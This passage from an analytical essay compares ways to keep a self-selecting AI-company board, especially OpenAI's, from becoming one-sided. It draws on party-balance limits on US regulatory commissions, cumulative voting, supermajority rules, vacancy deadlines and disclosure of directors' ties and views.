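| Oversight Board, at first | Meta and its co-chairs | Trustees | Meta chose both the co-chairs and the trustees |
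| Oversight Board, now | A committee of members, then a vote of the board | Trustees | Earlier members choose the board; Meta chooses the trustees |
| Wikimedia, community seats | Affiliates and voting volunteers, after the board's checks | The board | The board sets the rules on who may stand |
| Pacifica, under the 2003 rules | Delegates | Delegates, for 20 of 22 seats | Donating listeners and staff elect the delegates |
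| Google's council | Google | Google | Google's management |
| OpenAI Foundation | The sitting directors | The sitting directors | Earlier directors |

Only Pacifica took the final choice of board members away from both the incumbents and the company, and it had the worst conflicts. The Reuters trustees and Wikimedia let outsiders nominate candidates but kept the power to refuse them. This compromise can work for years, as it did at Wikimedia, because refusing a popular candidate is embarrassing, but it fails when the incumbents would rather be embarrassed than admit the candidate.

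Incumbents may also be able to repeal the outsiders' role, as Wikimedia's board did when it took community voting out of its bylaws. The Oversight Board's charter is harder to change, because amendments need the agreement of Meta, a majority of the board and a majority of the individual trustees. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, the directors alone could amend the rules, so a right of outside nomination written only into the bylaws would last only as long as a majority of directors wanted it. To make it last longer, the directors would have to let someone else block its repeal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the most likely candidates, because they already hold OpenAI to other promises about its board.

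## Seat limits and voting rules that protect minority views

A self-selecting board can limit its majority's power over vacancies without letting outsiders choose its members. It could cap the number of seats one group can hold, change how directors vote on candidates, or set a deadline for filling empty seats. Many of the United States government commissions that regulate business have long had such caps.

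### Party limits on American commissions

The president nominates the members of these commissions and the Senate confirms them. On a typical commission of five, no more than three members may belong to the same political party. The president's party can still win every vote, but the other members can argue against its decisions and alert Congress and the courts by dissenting publicly.

Critics long suspected that presidents got around the limit by choosing members of the other party who agreed with them. A 1976 report for a Senate committee concluded that presidents of both parties had avoided appointing "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested this suspicion on 578 people whom six presidents appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They used campaign donations to place each person on a scale from −2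 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative).

| President | Average score, own party | Average score, other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (from 1979) | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama (to 2014) | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

The Carter figures come from only 20 people and are very uncertain, but the later growth is clear. The average Democrat appointed by Reagan was almost exactly in the political centre. By the 2000s, Democrats appointed by a Republican president had much the same views as those chosen by Democratic presidents.

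The best explanation is that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats became rare, so a president could no longer easily find a competent member of the other party who agreed with him. Pressure from the Senate seems to matter less. In November 2013 the Senate let a simple majority move nominations to a vote, which should have allowed Obama to choose Republicans who were more liberal, but those he appointed over the next year were slightly more conservative than those of the year before.

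Feinstein and Hemel's results show that a seat limit can change the range of opinion on a board, provided that group membership predicts what people believe. They did not test whether mixed commissions make better decisions, and they warn that members may feel loyal to the president who appointed them, whatever their party.

The limit does not have to be law. The National Labor Relations Board has only a custom, dating from the 1950s, that the president's party takes no more than three of its five seats. Its members differed about as much as those of agencies with a legal limit, although disputes over nominations often left seats empty.

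### Why the limits have weakened

Since 2025 President Trump has largely stopped appointing Democrats to these commissions. In *Dismantling Independence*, Piper counted 23 full-time boards and commissions with some form of party limit and found that nine had no opposition members left. Over the same period the Senate confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. He can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies the same way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), though the Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate case. Within weeks of *Slaughter*, Trump removed both Democrats from the four-seat Election Assistance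 Commission, according to PBS's *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting*.

The ruling did not strike down the party limits themselves, and the National Law Review treats their future as an open question. Before the ruling, Sharfman and Morgan argued in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party* that the limits are unconstitutional and that hardly anyone could sue to enforce them. A company under investigation, for example, would have to prove that five Republicans had treated it differently than three Republicans and two Democrats would have.

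A president can also evade a valid limit. Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, points out in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter* that the law sets a maximum for one party but no minimum for the others. The president can leave the other seats empty or fill them with lifelong allies who become independents just before their nomination. In November 2026, for example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had one Democrat left, and Trump had nominated a third Republican while leaving a Democratic seat open, according to Law360's *Dems Vow More FCC Oversight, Want Their Seats Filled*. Coats (2026) reports in *Senator Warns of 'Staggering' Fallout From All-GOP FCC* that Senator Ron Wyden contends a commission of three Republicans and no other members would be illegal.

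The constitutional arguments concern the president's powers, so they don't apply to a seat limit at a private nonprofit. But that limit would have the same loopholes. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, a majority could elect a dissenter to satisfy the limit and remove that person the next day without cause. A seat limit therefore needs to come with protection from removal.

A seat limit also needs to be calculated from the number of directors in office, so that a majority can't comply by leaving seats empty. But then other people's departures can put a board in breach. McCauley and Toner held two of OpenAI's nine seats at the start of 2023. They would have exceeded a limit of one quarter that March, when the board shrank to seven. The rule would have to specify whether one of them must leave or the board must appoint somebody else.

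### Limits without a party register

Even party membership is hard to define. *Paved in Good Intentions*, a Virginia Law Review article, notes that a court could look at voter registration, past votes or other signs of allegiance, and that people can change most of these at will. There is no register of people's positions on the questions that divide AI companies' boards.

A bylaw requiring "a range of views on AI risk" without defining that range would probably leave directors wide discretion over how to meet it. Federal law similarly requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced". Interfaith groups sued over Trump's Religious Liberty Commission, whose 14 members included Evangelicals, Catholics and Orthodox Jews but no Muslims, Hindus, Sikhs or Buddhists. Judge John Cronan accepted that the groups had standing, according to SDNY Blog's *Trump's Religious Liberty Commission Need Not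 Have Perfect Balance*, but he dismissed the case in July 2026. *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit over makeup of Trump's Religious Liberty Commission* (Smith, 2026) reports his reasoning that the law doesn't specify how to achieve balance and that the president has wide discretion.

A more precise rule could limit the number of directors with ties to any one funder, employer or movement. A limit of one third of the board would have allowed two such directors among OpenAI's six in November 2023 and three among its eleven in December 2026.

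A limit of two directors with ties to the same funder would not have changed the board that fired Altman. Two of its directors had ties to Open Philanthropy, which had employed Toner and funded organisations that she and McCauley served. A broader rule that counted everyone whose organisation had taken the funder's money would, absurdly, have included Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, because of the 2017 grant to OpenAI. A funder limit is fairly easy to check, but in a field where one funder has supported so many organisations, it would exclude a lot of people who understand AI safety.

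**One employer.** Three of the 2026 directors have worked for Goldman Sachs or served on its board, which is also exactly the limit. But Goldman Sachs has employed many people, and a past job there is weak evidence of what someone thinks about AI. The rule would have more effect if it covered OpenAI itself and its business partners. Six of the eleven directors either work for OpenAI or have a commercial tie that critics have listed, which is twice the limit. This version would restrain management, although it would also count D'Angelo, who voted to fire Altman, toward the limit.

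The 2023 board had two, three or four directors from the effective altruism movement, depending on who counts as sympathetic to it. Whether the board complied with a limit on directors from any one movement could therefore have depended on the definition. If directors decided for themselves whether they belonged, they could say no. If the board decided, a majority could use the rule to keep out people it disliked.

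A movement limit could also fail the way party limits did in Reagan's time. Many people outside effective altruism share its fears about AI, so a board could obey the limit and still agree entirely about the danger.

Reserving seats for a rival group is riskier than limiting one group, because people who belong to neither cannot fill the reserved seats. James Adams, who belonged to neither major party, made this complaint about Delaware's party-balance rules for judges, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Carney v. Adams*. A federal appeals court agreed with him, but the Supreme Court threw out the case in 2020 for lack of standing. His constitutional argument would not apply to a private board, but reserving seats would still be unfair to people outside both groups. If an AI company reserved half its board seats for safety advocates and half for business leaders, an economist who was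 neither could not serve.

### How nine directors could fill three seats

Voting rules can protect a minority without anyone having to define who belongs to it. Suppose nine directors split five to four and have three empty seats to fill.

If a board split five to four fills three new seats one at a time by simple majority, the five win every vote and fill all three seats with their allies. The split becomes eight to four, and the minority's share of the votes falls from 44% to 33%.

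Cumulative voting gives the minority a better chance. The directors fill all three seats at once, and each director has three votes to spread across candidates or pool on one. The five have 15 votes and the four have 12. If the four put all 12 on one candidate, the five would need more than 36 votes to place three candidates ahead of theirs. The four therefore secure one seat, and the board becomes seven to five.

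The four can't be sure of a second seat, but they could win one if the majority tries to take all three. If the five spread their votes evenly over three candidates, each candidate gets five votes. The four could then give six votes each to two candidates and win two of the three seats.

A group can secure one of s seats if it has more than 1/(s + 1) of the votes. With three seats to fill, it needs more than a quarter, so three of the nine directors could secure a seat but two could not. With one seat to fill, it needs more than half, so the rule does not protect a minority. A majority could therefore defeat the rule by filling each vacancy as it arises, unless the bylaws require the board to wait and fill several together.

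The Senate long applied the same idea informally by confirming nominees to commissions in pairs, one from each party. Piper reports that roughly 90% of Federal Election Commission members took their seats this way up to 2020. The custom lasts only while each party needs the other's votes. Democratic senators have repeatedly asked for paired nominations to the FCC (Senate Commerce Committee, *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations*, 2026), but they have not been able to force the practice.

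Under a two-thirds rule, each appointment needs six of the nine votes, so the five must persuade at least one opponent. They would probably look for someone the most moderate of the four could accept. The rule therefore favours people who are not firmly aligned with either camp, whereas cumulative voting tends to bring in a loyal member of each. This makes the two-thirds rule the better choice in that respect if the board might otherwise split into two fixed blocs.

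The rule can cause deadlock because any four of the nine can block every candidate, and they may do so if they expect to gain from a smaller board. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar tradeoff in requiring commissions to decide by supermajority. That requirement would force the president's party to win over a member of the minority, but the commission might act slowly or not at all.

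Neither cumulative voting nor a two-thirds rule would have settled OpenAI's 2023 dispute over its three empty board seats. If the six remaining directors had split evenly, with three founders against three independents, cumulative voting could have given each side one seat and left them tied over the third. A two-thirds rule would have made no difference because it requires four of six votes, the same as a simple majority.

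Both rules also need limits on removing directors. In companies whose shareholders use cumulative voting, Delaware law generally stops a majority from removing a director without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that person. OpenAI's members could write a similar limit into their bylaws. They should be careful about which decisions need a supermajority, because such a requirement can protect management, as the two-thirds rule for dismissing OpenAI's chief executive does.

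### Rules for empty seats

The simplest remedy for a shrinking board is a deadline for filling empty seats. If a 90-day deadline had applied to each of the three OpenAI board seats that became vacant in 2023, the last deadline would have passed in October, before the board fired Altman. But directors who can't agree on a candidate will miss a deadline unless missing it has consequences.

A minimum board size can penalize a board for leaving seats empty. If OpenAI's board had been allowed only to elect directors whenever it had fewer than seven, Hurd's departure in July would have triggered that limit, and four directors could not have dismissed Altman in November. The rule would have kept a group from using a majority it gained only because other directors left. But it would also have let Altman protect himself, because he and two allies could have blocked every candidate and kept the board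 from doing anything else.

Federal commissions show the problems with both strict and loose rules on a quorum, the number of members who must take part. Piper reports that two employment boards lacked a quorum for several months after Trump's dismissals and could not decide workers' cases. Kelliher describes the opposite problem at commissions where a quorum is a majority of the members in office, which allows a sole remaining member to act alone. The five-seat Commodity Futures Trading Commission has run with a single member for more than a year. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws define a quorum in the same way. A board could reduce this risk by requiring votes from a majority of all its seats, including vacant ones, to remove a director. If OpenAI had counted all nine seats of January 2023, removing Altman from the board would have taken five votes, one more than his opponents had.

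A fallback appointer does more to break a deadlock. The decision in *Libertarian Party of Ohio v. Degee Wilhem* quotes a state law under which the governor chose six members of a commission, three from each of two lists. Those six had 30 days to elect a seventh with no party affiliation. If they failed, the chief justice of the state's supreme court had another 30 days to appoint one.

Under the same timetable, OpenAI's board would have been back to nine members by the end of September 2023. The four directors who wanted Altman gone would then have needed to convince one of three newcomers, some of whom might have owed their seats to neither side. That would have tested their evidence better than a vote among people who had been quarrelling for months. But it might also have prevented a justified dismissal if the newcomers knew too little about the company to judge.

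Who the appointer is matters even if the appointer never acts. A side that expects a favourable choice will let the deadline pass, while the other side will make concessions to avoid it. For example, if the appointer usually picked senior executives, Altman's allies might have had little reason to compromise. A fallback also brings back the problem of outside selection, since somebody has to choose the appointer.

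### Publishing directors' ties and opinions

A board could publish a table of each director's past employers, funders, investments and stated positions on the main questions about AI. Outsiders have had to piece together this information about OpenAI's directors from tax filings, old web pages and court evidence.

Publishing evidence that a board is one-sided might not change whom it appoints. The Federal Election Commission put a searchable database of campaign donors online in July 1998, which made it much easier to check whether a nominee really supported the other party. Feinstein and Hemel found no sign that this led presidents to choose more genuine opponents, though senators and lobbyists could already get the records with some effort. A self-selecting board faces no Senate vote, so it could publish such evidence and keep appointing like-minded members.

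Disclosing facts about money and jobs is easiest to defend because it helps outsiders spot conflicts of interest, and false entries are fairly easy to expose. Stated positions are more useful for judging whether a board is homogeneous, but a majority could use them to reject anyone who disagreed, and campaigners could use them to demand a director's removal, much as Google's employees did with Kay Coles James.

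Candidates would also have reasons to hide or fake their views. In late 2023, soon after Bankman-Fried's conviction, someone with ties to effective altruism would have been tempted to play them down. A candidate for a seat meant for a safety advocate could claim a high probability of catastrophe without giving anything up. Feinstein and Hemel looked for this kind of pretence among FCC commissioners by comparing their donations in the eight years before and after appointment. They found little change, which suggests that few had misrepresented their views. But donations are harder to fake than a paragraph about AI risk written the week before an interview, because they cost money and build up over years.

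Boards should therefore give more weight to what candidates wrote, funded or worked on before a seat was available. To track current opinions, they could survey directors anonymously with the same questions each year and publish the spread of answers. If all eleven directors put the risk of catastrophe below 1%, outsiders would learn that the board was homogeneous without learning which director to attack. Anonymity would be imperfect on such a small board, but directors would have less reason to perform and would find it less embarrassing to change their minds.

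### Comparing the designs

The table assumes that a majority can't repeal the rule or remove the people it protects.

| Design | Resists a belief-based faction? | Resists management? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one funder or outside employer | Partly; misses people who share beliefs but no paymaster | Little | Excludes experts in a small field |
| Limit on employees and business partners | No | Yes, where loyalty follows money | Loses directors who know the industry |
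| Limit on one movement | Only if members admit belonging | No | Someone must judge people's beliefs |
| Cumulative voting | Stops a majority faction taking every seat, but helps a minority faction win one | Same effect on management's allies | Rewards organised blocs; needs several vacancies at once |
| Two-thirds vote for appointments | Yes, while opponents hold more than a third of the votes | Yes, on the same condition | Deadlock and empty seats |
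| Minimum board size | Stops a faction exploiting departures | Poorly; allies can freeze the board | Paralysis |
| Deadline with a fallback appointer | Yes, if the appointer is outside the faction | Yes, if management can't influence the appointer | Gives an outsider power; one side may stall |
| Published jobs, funders and investments | Weakly | Helps expose conflicts of interest | Some loss of privacy |
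| Published opinions | Exposes homogeneity if answers are honest | Little; loyalty rarely shows in stated opinions | Tests of belief, concealment and performance |
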